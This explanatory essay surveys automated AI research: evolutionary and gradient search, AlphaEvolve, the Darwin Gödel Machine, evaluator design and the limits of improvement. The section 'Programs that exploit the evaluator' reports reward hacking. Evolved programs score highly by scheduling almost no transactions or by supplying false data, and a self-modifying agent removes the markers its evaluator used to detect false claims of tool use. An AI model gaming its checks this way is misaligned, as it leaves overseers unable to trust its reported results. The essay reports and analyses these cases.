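A program with backpropagation doesn't need blind search to set its weights. A score is one number for the whole network, so finding out from scores alone which way to move each of a million weights takes about a million tests. Backpropagation works backwards through the network's arithmetic and calculates all million directions together, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. With a billion weights, the number of tests rises a thousandfold, but backpropagation still takes about twice as much computation as running the network.

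Picking random directions does not avoid the problem because, as in Fisher's model, most of a random step is wasted. With a million weights, typically only about a thousandth of the step's length is in the most useful direction. The computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen explains in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* that neuroevolution changes weights at random, so a network may get worse before it gets better.

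Gradients give AI developers a large advantage over natural selection, which has none. Developers can use gradients to set billions of weights and search over a much smaller number of design choices. The computation needed to replay evolution without gradients would therefore be a poor estimate of how much a sensible search needs.

Researchers can't use an ordinary gradient to decide whether to add a layer or replace an addition with a multiplication, because neither change can be made in small steps. DARTS partly avoids this problem by running all the available operations at once, using gradients to adjust the weight of each, and keeping the ones with the most weight. It still chooses only among operations that people supplied.

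Gradients also point towards a higher score when the score is misleading. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they selected robots for a short straight-line distance to the exit, only three of 40 runs solved the maze, because the robots went into dead ends. A gradient based on that distance would have led into the same dead ends. When they instead selected robots for behaving differently from earlier ones, 39 runs solved the maze.

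### Primer and Lion

Google researchers next applied program search to methods that already worked well. *Primer* (2021) describes a search that modified the transformer by changing basic operations in its code. The resulting model needed less than half as much computation as the original to reach the same quality on the search task. The two changes that gave the most reliable gains were squaring the output of a common activation function and mixing each word's information with that of its neighbours during the attention step.

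The paper reports equally large gains with other code, data and training settings. Other people's later use of the squared activation function supports part of this. The function appears in the NanoGPT speedrun and in Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models, the largest of which has 340 billion weights. Neither case confirms the factor of two, because the speedrun introduced the function together with several other changes, and Nvidia's use of it doesn't show how much it helps.

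*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports a similar search for an optimiser. The search began with a standard optimiser and evolved its code. After the researchers had simplified the result, they called it Lion. Its rule is

new w = w − η(sign(m) + λw),

where w is a weight, η is the learning rate, m is a blend of recent gradients, and λ is a small number that pulls the weight towards zero. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from that pull every weight moves by the same amount, whether its gradient is large or tiny. Lion stores one running average for each weight, while Adam, the usual choice, stores two.

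The paper reports that Lion matched or beat Adam on language tasks, and that Google uses it in a system that predicts clicks on search adverts. The paper also identifies cases where Lion gave little or no reliable gain. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) adds that the abrupt switch between +1 and −1 can keep some models from settling.

Independent tests of Lion on language models were less favourable. In 2023, Jean Kaddour and colleagues trained models with a fixed amount of computation and found that Lion's gains disappeared when the ordinary method lowered its learning rate fully by the end of training. In 2024, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found Lion and Adam did about equally well. So the search produced a simple, usable rule that needs less memory but doesn't clearly improve how well models learn.

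### Gains that fade in larger models

Training 20,000 candidates at full size would take about 20,000 times as much computation as training one finished model, so researchers use proxies, such as smaller models, shorter training runs or easier data, in place of the real target. The 2018 image search trained small networks for 25 passes through the data, then enlarged the best ones and trained them for 600 passes.

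The best design on a proxy may not be the best at full size. When Li and Talwalkar trained four image designs that DARTS had found, the one that ranked first after 100 passes came last after 600, and the one that ranked third finished first.

Testing more candidates also increases how much luck inflates the top score. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but random variation in training shifts each score by about 0.1 percentage points, as it did in Li and Talwalkar's image tests. The top score will be about 0.3 points too high. Many published advantages in this field are no larger than that, so researchers need to retrain the winner several times before they can tell a better design from a lucky one.

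A real gain on a small model can shrink as the model grows. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared optimisers after tuning each one carefully. The best, including the human-designed Muon, trained models with 100 million weights about 1.4 times as fast as the standard method, but models with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* describes a large gap between proxy and target tasks, and uses extra rounds of selection on bigger tasks to deal with it.

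### A learning rule that a machine discovered

The strongest result so far is in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. People have usually written the rule that determines how an agent changes after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer learning such a rule in toy environments. The rule also worked on Atari video games, though not as well as the best human-designed rules.

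Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind then scaled up the idea in *disco rl*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They searched over rules for updating how an agent acts and what it predicts. The rule was itself a neural network that took in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learned with this rule in many games. The program then calculated how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the rule to increase them. Gradients therefore guided both the search over rules and the agents' own learning.

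The Disco57 version learned from 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on them, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is a human tester's score. The team's abstract, reprinted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, claims that the rule surpassed all existing ones on this benchmark. Those include MuZero, DeepMind's leading human-designed system.

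Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which played no part in its discovery. This is better evidence of a general improvement than the Atari score alone, because the search used the Atari games and the rule could have become specialised for them. A second version, Disco103, learned from a wider variety of environments and did better still. The rule also learned to make predictions that no one had specified, such as when a large reward was approaching.

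The search found a rule that beat the best ones people had written, so it did more than rediscover known techniques. It is less clear which part of the method was responsible. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such rules. People still chose the form of the rule, the agents' networks and the games. A game gives an exact score within minutes, and a search for better general reasoning would need an evaluator nearly as fast, which would be much harder to build.

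## Automated search guided by language models

Programs such as AutoML-Zero picked their mutations at random from a list that people had written. A large language model has learned from vast amounts of code and papers about algorithms, so it can propose the kind of edit that a programmer might try. Since about 2023, researchers have used these models in place of random mutation and kept the rest of the evolutionary loop. This guides the search much more, but mostly with human knowledge that the model learned before the search began.

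### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known of these systems. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. A common test problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator checks that no circle overlaps another or crosses the edge of the square, then adds up the radii. The starting program might place 25 equal circles in a five-by-five grid and put a tiny one in a gap, which scores about 2.54.

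*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows.

1. The system picks programs from a database of earlier candidates and their scores.
2. It combines them with the user's instructions in a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new program, which enters the database only if it is correct and ranks highly.

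The database also has to preserve variety, or every candidate would soon descend from one early success. One method keeps several populations, called islands, which rarely exchange programs. Another, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to produce many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, to produce better ones. The search does not retrain either model, so any progress accumulates in the database.

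An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used the same loop in 2023 to evolve a single short function inside a program that people had written. One of its problems concerned cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line. The human-written part added points one by one, in an order set by the evolved function. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve can change whole programs instead of one function.

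### What the model adds to mutation

Suppose a program would improve only if ten of its instructions changed together. A blind search using AutoML-Zero's 65 operations would have 65^10, or about 10^18, ways to choose the ten operations, even without counting the choice of inputs. A language model can write ten lines that fit together in one attempt, because it has learned which pieces of code usually go together. Two programs that are ten mutations apart for a blind search may therefore be one step apart for a language model, so the search can reach improvements it would otherwise miss.

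In the formula N/(r × e), using a language model raises e, the value of each trial, but lowers r, the number of trials a year. AutoML-Zero could test tens of trillions of tiny programs, while FunSearch needed on the order of a million proposals from its language model. We can't calculate e by dividing one number by the other, because the two systems worked on different problems, but a guided search clearly has to get much more out of each trial.

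The value of e also depends on the subject. A language model proposes good changes to sorting programs partly because people have written about sorting for seventy years. It may help much less with a kind of mind that nobody has described. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, add that agents left to choose every step of a long search tend to favour familiar ideas and whichever candidate is currently ahead, biases that a blind search does not have.

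### Results in mathematics and at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solution on roughly 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. The system also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when applying the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The saving is about 2%, but it compounds when a program applies the method recursively to large matrices. The search also developed the procedure that found this method, through 15 successive mutations.

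Where AlphaEvolve only matched a known solution, its language models may have learned something about that solution from their training data. That can't explain the cases where it beat the record, which are the best evidence that the loop finds new things.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. The first three results below come from the 2025 announcement, and the others from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year.

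| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| The scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity, on average |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used by Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Storage rules in Google's Spanner database | 20% less write amplification (data written per unit of data submitted) |
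| A large transformer at the payments company Klarna | Training speed doubled, with better quality |
| Models of molecular forces at the software company Schrödinger | Training and use about four times faster |
| A neural network that plans flows in power grids | Finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |

All these figures come from Google or its customers. The two accounts don't report how many projects failed, or what engineers with the same time and computing resources would have achieved. AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), so outsiders can now test more of these results themselves.

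The Gemini result shows why a large gain on one part may do little for the whole. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that speedup cut total training time by 1%, the routine accounted for only about 5% of the total, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, ordinary research saves another 1% of computation about every three or four days.

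The 2026 account gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time. It reports that Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, and that the system found better cache-management rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. If such results are typical, the system saves a lot of engineering time even when the gain is small. The gains at Klarna and Schrödinger were probably larger because fewer specialists had already tuned their code.

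Most of these changes make a computer do the same work faster. The power-grid network became more capable, but only at one task whose answers a computer can check. None of the reported results is a general gain in intelligence, although faster training lets a company train a somewhat larger model in the same time.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves a program chosen by its users, while the Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

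The search started with a coding agent, a language model connected to tools that let it read, write and run programs. This agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The search kept an archive of working agents and chose a parent from it in each round. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of the parent's failures and suggested one improvement, which the parent then made to a copy of its own code. The search tested each new agent on ten programming tasks and gave the more promising agents longer tests.

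The search chose parents with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its offspring that could still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker one.

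After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in published software, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks. It rose only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so some of the gain on the small sample may have been luck.

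Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The search raised the SWE-bench score by 30 points when it let improved agents make the changes, and by 19 points when the starting agent made every change. The 11-point difference is modest evidence that an agent can get better at improving itself. Also, 51% of the agents from the first method could still edit code, compared with about 33% from the second. But the first run cost about $22,000 and the second about $10,000, so the two methods did not have equal resources.

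The last row shows how little the edits achieved without selection. That version replaced its agent with each working successor, even one that scored worse. The version that always changed the best agent, which is close to ordinary hill climbing, is a fairer test of the archive. It trailed the full method by about ten points on SWE-bench and by four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. The line of agents that led to the SWE-bench winner included two that scored lower than their parents. Avida's programs also sometimes had to get worse before they improved.

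The search improved the code around the language model but left the model itself unchanged. The new code let the agent, for instance, view selected lines of a file, replace one piece of text at a time, and make several attempts before choosing the best. Developers of coding agents already knew about these features, and the researchers had deliberately started from a very simple agent. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, and did worse than the best commercial agents.

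Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. The improvements found on Polyglot, where the search had tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, hardly carried over. With either of two Claude models, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point. The starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini after 80 rounds of evolution.

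Later systems let the search change more of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose measure of an agent's promise takes all its descendants into account. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

Organon, the system that Ahmed and colleagues built at Huawei, can change its rules for choosing parents, its memory, its diagnostic tools and the instructions it gives to helper agents, but it can't change the official evaluator. If a change doesn't work, Organon can undo it and keep the candidates found so far. On ten programming-contest problems, its average score on hidden tests was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, a search method that can adapt only some of its own parts. But Organon's budget is measured in attempts, each of which is a whole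 job for a helper agent, so an equal number of attempts may not mean equal computation.

### Evolution against simpler methods

A system with a language model, an archive and an evaluator can succeed even if the archive contributes little, because a good language model might find the same answer after enough independent attempts. In architecture search, random search had already performed almost as well as much more elaborate methods. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported the same about code evolution. They ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and included tests on machine-learning competition problems.

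The number of runs matters as well. For example, 8,000 proposals could make up 40 separate searches of 200 steps or 200 searches of 40 steps. Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research studied this choice in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026). They tested three evolutionary strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the language model. They ran each strategy on each task from 40 independent starts, for 200 steps each.

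Two of the tasks were geometry problems, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other tasks were to schedule transactions, to send data cheaply to several places (Cloudcast), and to schedule the work of a language-model service (PRISM).

The ranking of the strategies depended on the budget. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one start and first with 40. Making each search longer often stopped helping after a point. AdaEvolve did best at transaction scheduling with 40 steps per start, and EvoX did best on PRISM with 60. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four starts of 196 steps, but OpenEvolve did best with 36 starts of 22. Oved and colleagues don't know how to predict the best split between starts and steps without running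 the experiment. A paper that compares methods by a single run of each can therefore easily rank the wrong one first.

In October 2026 the same team argued in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) that counting proposals was itself misleading. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens largely determines how much computation a proposal takes. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so it is much longer than a prompt that only describes the task. The team found that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times as much computation.

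The next table compares the two methods when both had the same number of tokens. Each figure is the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent attempts, so 1.00 means evolution gave no advantage. The ranges cover the three strategies.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | Not tested |
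| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | Not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | Not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | Not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage "largely vanishes", and suggest that the Heilbronn problem is different because editing a good program keeps improving it, which suits hill climbing. But the results with Gemini favour evolution much more, and nobody has explained why its advantage on Cloudcast went from almost nothing to more than 50%.

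The percentages can also make a useful gain look trivial. On circle packing, the best evolved programs scored 2.636, about equal to the best packing known. An advantage of 4% implies that the independent attempts reached only about 2.53, roughly the score of the simple grid, so the 4% covered nearly the whole gap between the simple grid and the best known packing.

Independent attempts also reach diminishing returns sooner than evolutionary search. Doubling their number at the end of the experiment improved the best circle packing by 0.00% and the best Heilbronn score by 1.37%, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. As with any series of unrelated draws, new records became rare. The comparison ended at 28 to 48 million tokens because there were no more independent attempts, and a larger budget would probably have favoured evolutionary search.

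Researchers disagree about which parts of the loop matter. According to Oved and colleagues, Jacob Beck and colleagues argued in 2026 that a search could do without an archive and keep sampling edits to the best solution so far. This conflicts with the result from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored ten points lower when it always changed the best agent. Another team found on one task that having the model think longer about each candidate helped more than producing more candidates, which would mean that raising e helped more than raising r. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the loop does not depend entirely on Google's models.

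### Programs that exploit the evaluator

The highest-scoring program in the transaction-scheduling experiment, produced by AdaEvolve, scheduled only one transaction from each of the three workloads of 100. Programs scored better if their schedules finished sooner, and the evaluator checked that a schedule contained no repeated or invalid transactions, but not that it contained all of them.

| Strategy | Best score with 40 starts | Transactions scheduled |
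|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

EvoX ranked last, although it was the only strategy whose best program completed the task. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent attempts fell from a factor of five to 2%.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 starts ended with this exploit, so a researcher who ran only one start would probably have missed it. More search makes such discoveries more likely, because the search keeps the highest-scoring programs regardless of how they got their scores. Selection then spreads the exploit as it would a useful gene. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs from one start all used the same trick.

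Other evaluators had similar gaps. Cloudcast's evaluator calculated costs from network data that the program supplied, so it could make its plan look cheaper by supplying false data. In PRISM, a program could score well while serving only 2% of requests, though the team excluded such programs from the results. The two geometry problems had no exploits, because their evaluators checked the finished arrangement of circles or points.

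Agents that modify themselves can exploit evaluators too. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect these false claims. In the main SWE-bench experiment, the model that suggested improvements could see the tests that decided whether an agent had solved each task. Zhang and colleagues checked the modified code by hand and found no answers copied from the tests. The gains with Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't rule out copying, since they were measured on the same benchmark. But the agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on a different benchmark, Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2%.

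An engineer can close a known gap, for instance by requiring every transaction to appear. Finding a gap is harder when nobody can say exactly what a complete solution looks like.

### Why success depends on the evaluator

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that systems use to judge their own improvement. The strongest are formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, and the weakest is a model's assessment of its own work. The survey finds that systems with stronger signals show stronger demonstrated improvement. We would expect some of this pattern even if the signals had no effect on improvement, because a gain is hard to demonstrate without a good way to measure it.

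Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes get worse when they try. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original meaning. A program that packs circles gets an exact score every time, but a model that judges its own translation may not notice the errors that matter most.

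Building a good evaluator can take more work than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, although Google DeepMind's 2025 account reports that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. This supports Brooks's point that people only shift their ingenuity elsewhere.

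A search for greater intelligence would need a score that covers most intellectual work, and no cheap one exists. Cheap tests are usually narrow. A system could improve at programming contests without getting better at planning an experiment, just as Tryon's rats got better at his maze but not at others. Broader tests soon become expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, so testing a million agents the same way would cost about $350 million. Some of the most valuable work, such as choosing a research question, may be impossible to judge for years. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of what deserves evaluation as a separate problem that better verifiers would not solve.

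Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which takes little compute and is a broader test than coding. The NanoGPT speedrun uses this score, and larger language models that predict text better have generally been better at many other tasks. A search could use it to look for better architectures and training methods without a definition of intelligence. But each trial would need a training run, and some gains on small models shrink or disappear on large ones. Scores on ordinary text may also miss improvements that appear only when a model works on a hard problem for several hours.

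## How much room for improvement remains

Even a fast search with a perfect evaluator finds nothing once no better design exists. A system could have room to improve in three ways. It might do better at a task that people already do, as when a chess program wins more games. It might do the same job with less computation or data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made the existing abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 faster and cheaper. Or it might gain an ability that no present mind has. These kinds of improvement overlap, because a developer can use the computation saved to train a larger model, but good evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

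### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

Two careful children who play noughts and crosses always draw, and more intelligence wouldn't help either of them win. Draughts has the same limit, though reaching it takes much more skill. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Chess probably is too, and the best programs may be close to perfect play. They draw with one another so often that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from lopsided positions.

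Chance also sets ceilings. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Small errors in weather measurements grow until detailed forecasts fail about two weeks ahead, however good the forecaster. Text has a ceiling of this kind as well. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses a standard formula for a language model's error, L, after training on D words:

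L = E + B/D^β,

where B and β are constants and E is the part that no model can remove, because writers are partly unpredictable. The researchers behind Chinchilla put E at about 1.7 for one body of web text, equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely pieces of text each time.

A model close to E may still have much ability left to gain. Learning to predict the last line of a difficult proof, for example, hardly improves its average score, because such lines are rare, but may require the model to follow the whole proof.

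Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians will therefore never run out of theorems, though his result doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are useful or feasible to prove.

### Past the human level in games

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days it won 100–0 against the earlier version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. A longer run reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version. A gap of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning, so this gap implies odds of about 4,000 to one. Ratings from games between similar programs may exaggerate the difference, but learning showed no sign of stalling near the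 level of the best people, and nothing in the rules of Go gives a reason for it to stall there.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) draws a less hopeful lesson from games. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But Elo, which measures playing strength in chess and Go, is a logarithmic scale. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad is right that each further step took a multiple of the computation before it, but whether the steps were small depends on the unit used to measure them.

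Superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. One of the team, a good amateur, then learned the program's strategy and beat KataGo himself. The strategy worked because KataGo misjudged a type of position that even a beginner can learn to read.

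Games also have an exact measure of success, which most intellectual work lacks. We have less reason to expect superhuman ability from a language model that learns only to imitate human writing than from a program that learns by winning. Success in games is therefore weak evidence that a search would surpass human ability in science or politics, though it is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit.

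### The words behind a model and the words behind a child

The usual benchmark for efficiency is a human upbringing. The leading closed companies don't publish how much text they use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it judges that its larger model's reasoning trails the frontier by about three to six months, and reports training that model on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word.

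*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts a child's total at about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. The model had about 250,000 times as many, or between 130,000 and 500,000 times as many across that range. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million words for a person of college age, which lowers the ratio to about 70,000.

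The model also learned far more than any child does. It can write in many languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, so it is fairer to compare the two on a single ability, such as grammar. Children process the grammar of their language much as adults do by about age five, after some 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions correctly. *Reading Without a Reader* follows a larger but still small model, with 410 million weights, which chose the grammatical sentence of a pair about 80% of the time after 300 billion tokens. That is over 2,000 times as many words as a child needs to learn grammar. The wider knowledge of the first model therefore explains some of the gap, but a large gap remains.

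Frank offers one possible reason. He analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child can say a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is age. If children merely accumulated experience at a steady rate, κ would be 1. His estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, the odds rise more than sevenfold between 20 and 24 months, while steady accumulation would raise them by a fifth. GPT-2 models that Frank trained on 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of about 1.

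Children get better at learning words as they go. Frank suggests that this is because their brains mature and process speech faster, and because they use words they know to work out new ones. He warns that the evidence is a statistical fit rather than an experiment, and that parents' reports partly measure how well a child can speak. If he is right, a developer could gain a lot by finding a training method that also gets better at learning as it goes.

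### What the comparison leaves out

Children are born with a brain design and ways of learning that evolution found through a search far larger than any training run. But they cannot inherit much stored knowledge, because the human genome's roughly three billion letters fit in 750 megabytes, while 33 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 100 terabytes. Most of what children inherit must be a good way to learn. Such a method can evidently be compact, though it may still be hard to find.

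Children also see, hear and touch things, and people answer them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as DeepSeek's training text. Much of that is repetition, however, because what a child sees often changes little from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn language well and reason normally, so sight can't explain most of the gap. *Baby Scale* (2026) says the gap probably has many causes, including the model's architecture, training method and data.

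### Computation is much harder to compare

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching what a brain does would probably take between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, with 10^15 as a rough central figure. Matching a human brain's first 18 years, or about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, would therefore take about 6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of 100.

Training a language model takes about six operations for each active weight and each token. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its weights at a time, which gives

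6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 operations,

not counting the later stages of training. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

| Comparison | Model divided by person | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Words, DeepSeek's model and a child of 13 | 250,000 | 130,000–500,000 |
| Operations, DeepSeek's model and a person of 18 | 17 | 0.2–1,700 |
| Operations, Grok 4 and a person of 18 | 900 | 9–90,000 |

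The ranges for computation reflect only uncertainty about the brain, and would be wider if they included uncertainty about the models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative". A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading 2026 model, or about 2,300 times the computation in a human upbringing. At the low end of the range for DeepSeek, the model used less computation than a human upbringing.

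The large gap is therefore in data. On these figures, AI might use only slightly more computation than a brain, though it could also use thousands of times more, as people often say. A method that learned from as few words as a child does might even need more computation than current methods, if it had to process each word more thoroughly. It would still be valuable in fields where little text exists.

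### How far software could go

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI software could become roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its effective limits, starting from the first AI that could do all of AI research by itself. Better software and more computation together have recently produced about one order of magnitude of progress a year, so the estimate is equivalent to about 6 to 16 years of progress at that combined rate.

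The estimate starts with the gap between that AI's learning efficiency and a human brain's, then adds gains beyond the brain. A brain has a vast number of connections and only a few decades of experience to train them, so it may be far from the best balance of size and data. Only a small part of what a person experiences is relevant to, say, physics. Some people learn much faster than others with nearly the same brain. Unlike software, a brain also has to grow from cells, run on food and fit in a skull. Finally, someone might discover better principles of learning than the brain uses.

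The first part is based on evidence, though the table shows how imprecise that evidence is. The rest is mostly opinion. The author interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess the size of each, and he calls the results "especially speculative". He added the item about better principles only after a reviewer noticed it was missing. When a reader complained that the paper had no evidence about the limits, he replied that finding several plausible ways to beat the brain was itself informative. Such a list is informative, but it can't show where the gains end. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his simulation had assumed.

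Progress in AI algorithms could stall, as it has for many algorithms outside AI. Forethought's 2025 report describes a survey of algorithms for many kinds of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. On very large problems, close to half of the kinds had seen basically no gain in efficiency over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Some algorithms stop improving because they approach a mathematical limit, as sorting did. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items at best halves the possibilities, so any method that sorts by comparisons needs at least log₂(n!) of them in the worst case. Sorting methods came close to that number long ago. No one has proved such a limit for learning to reason, and AI training is in the fast-improving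 group for now.

### Why physics doesn't settle it

Physics does set one firm limit on computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

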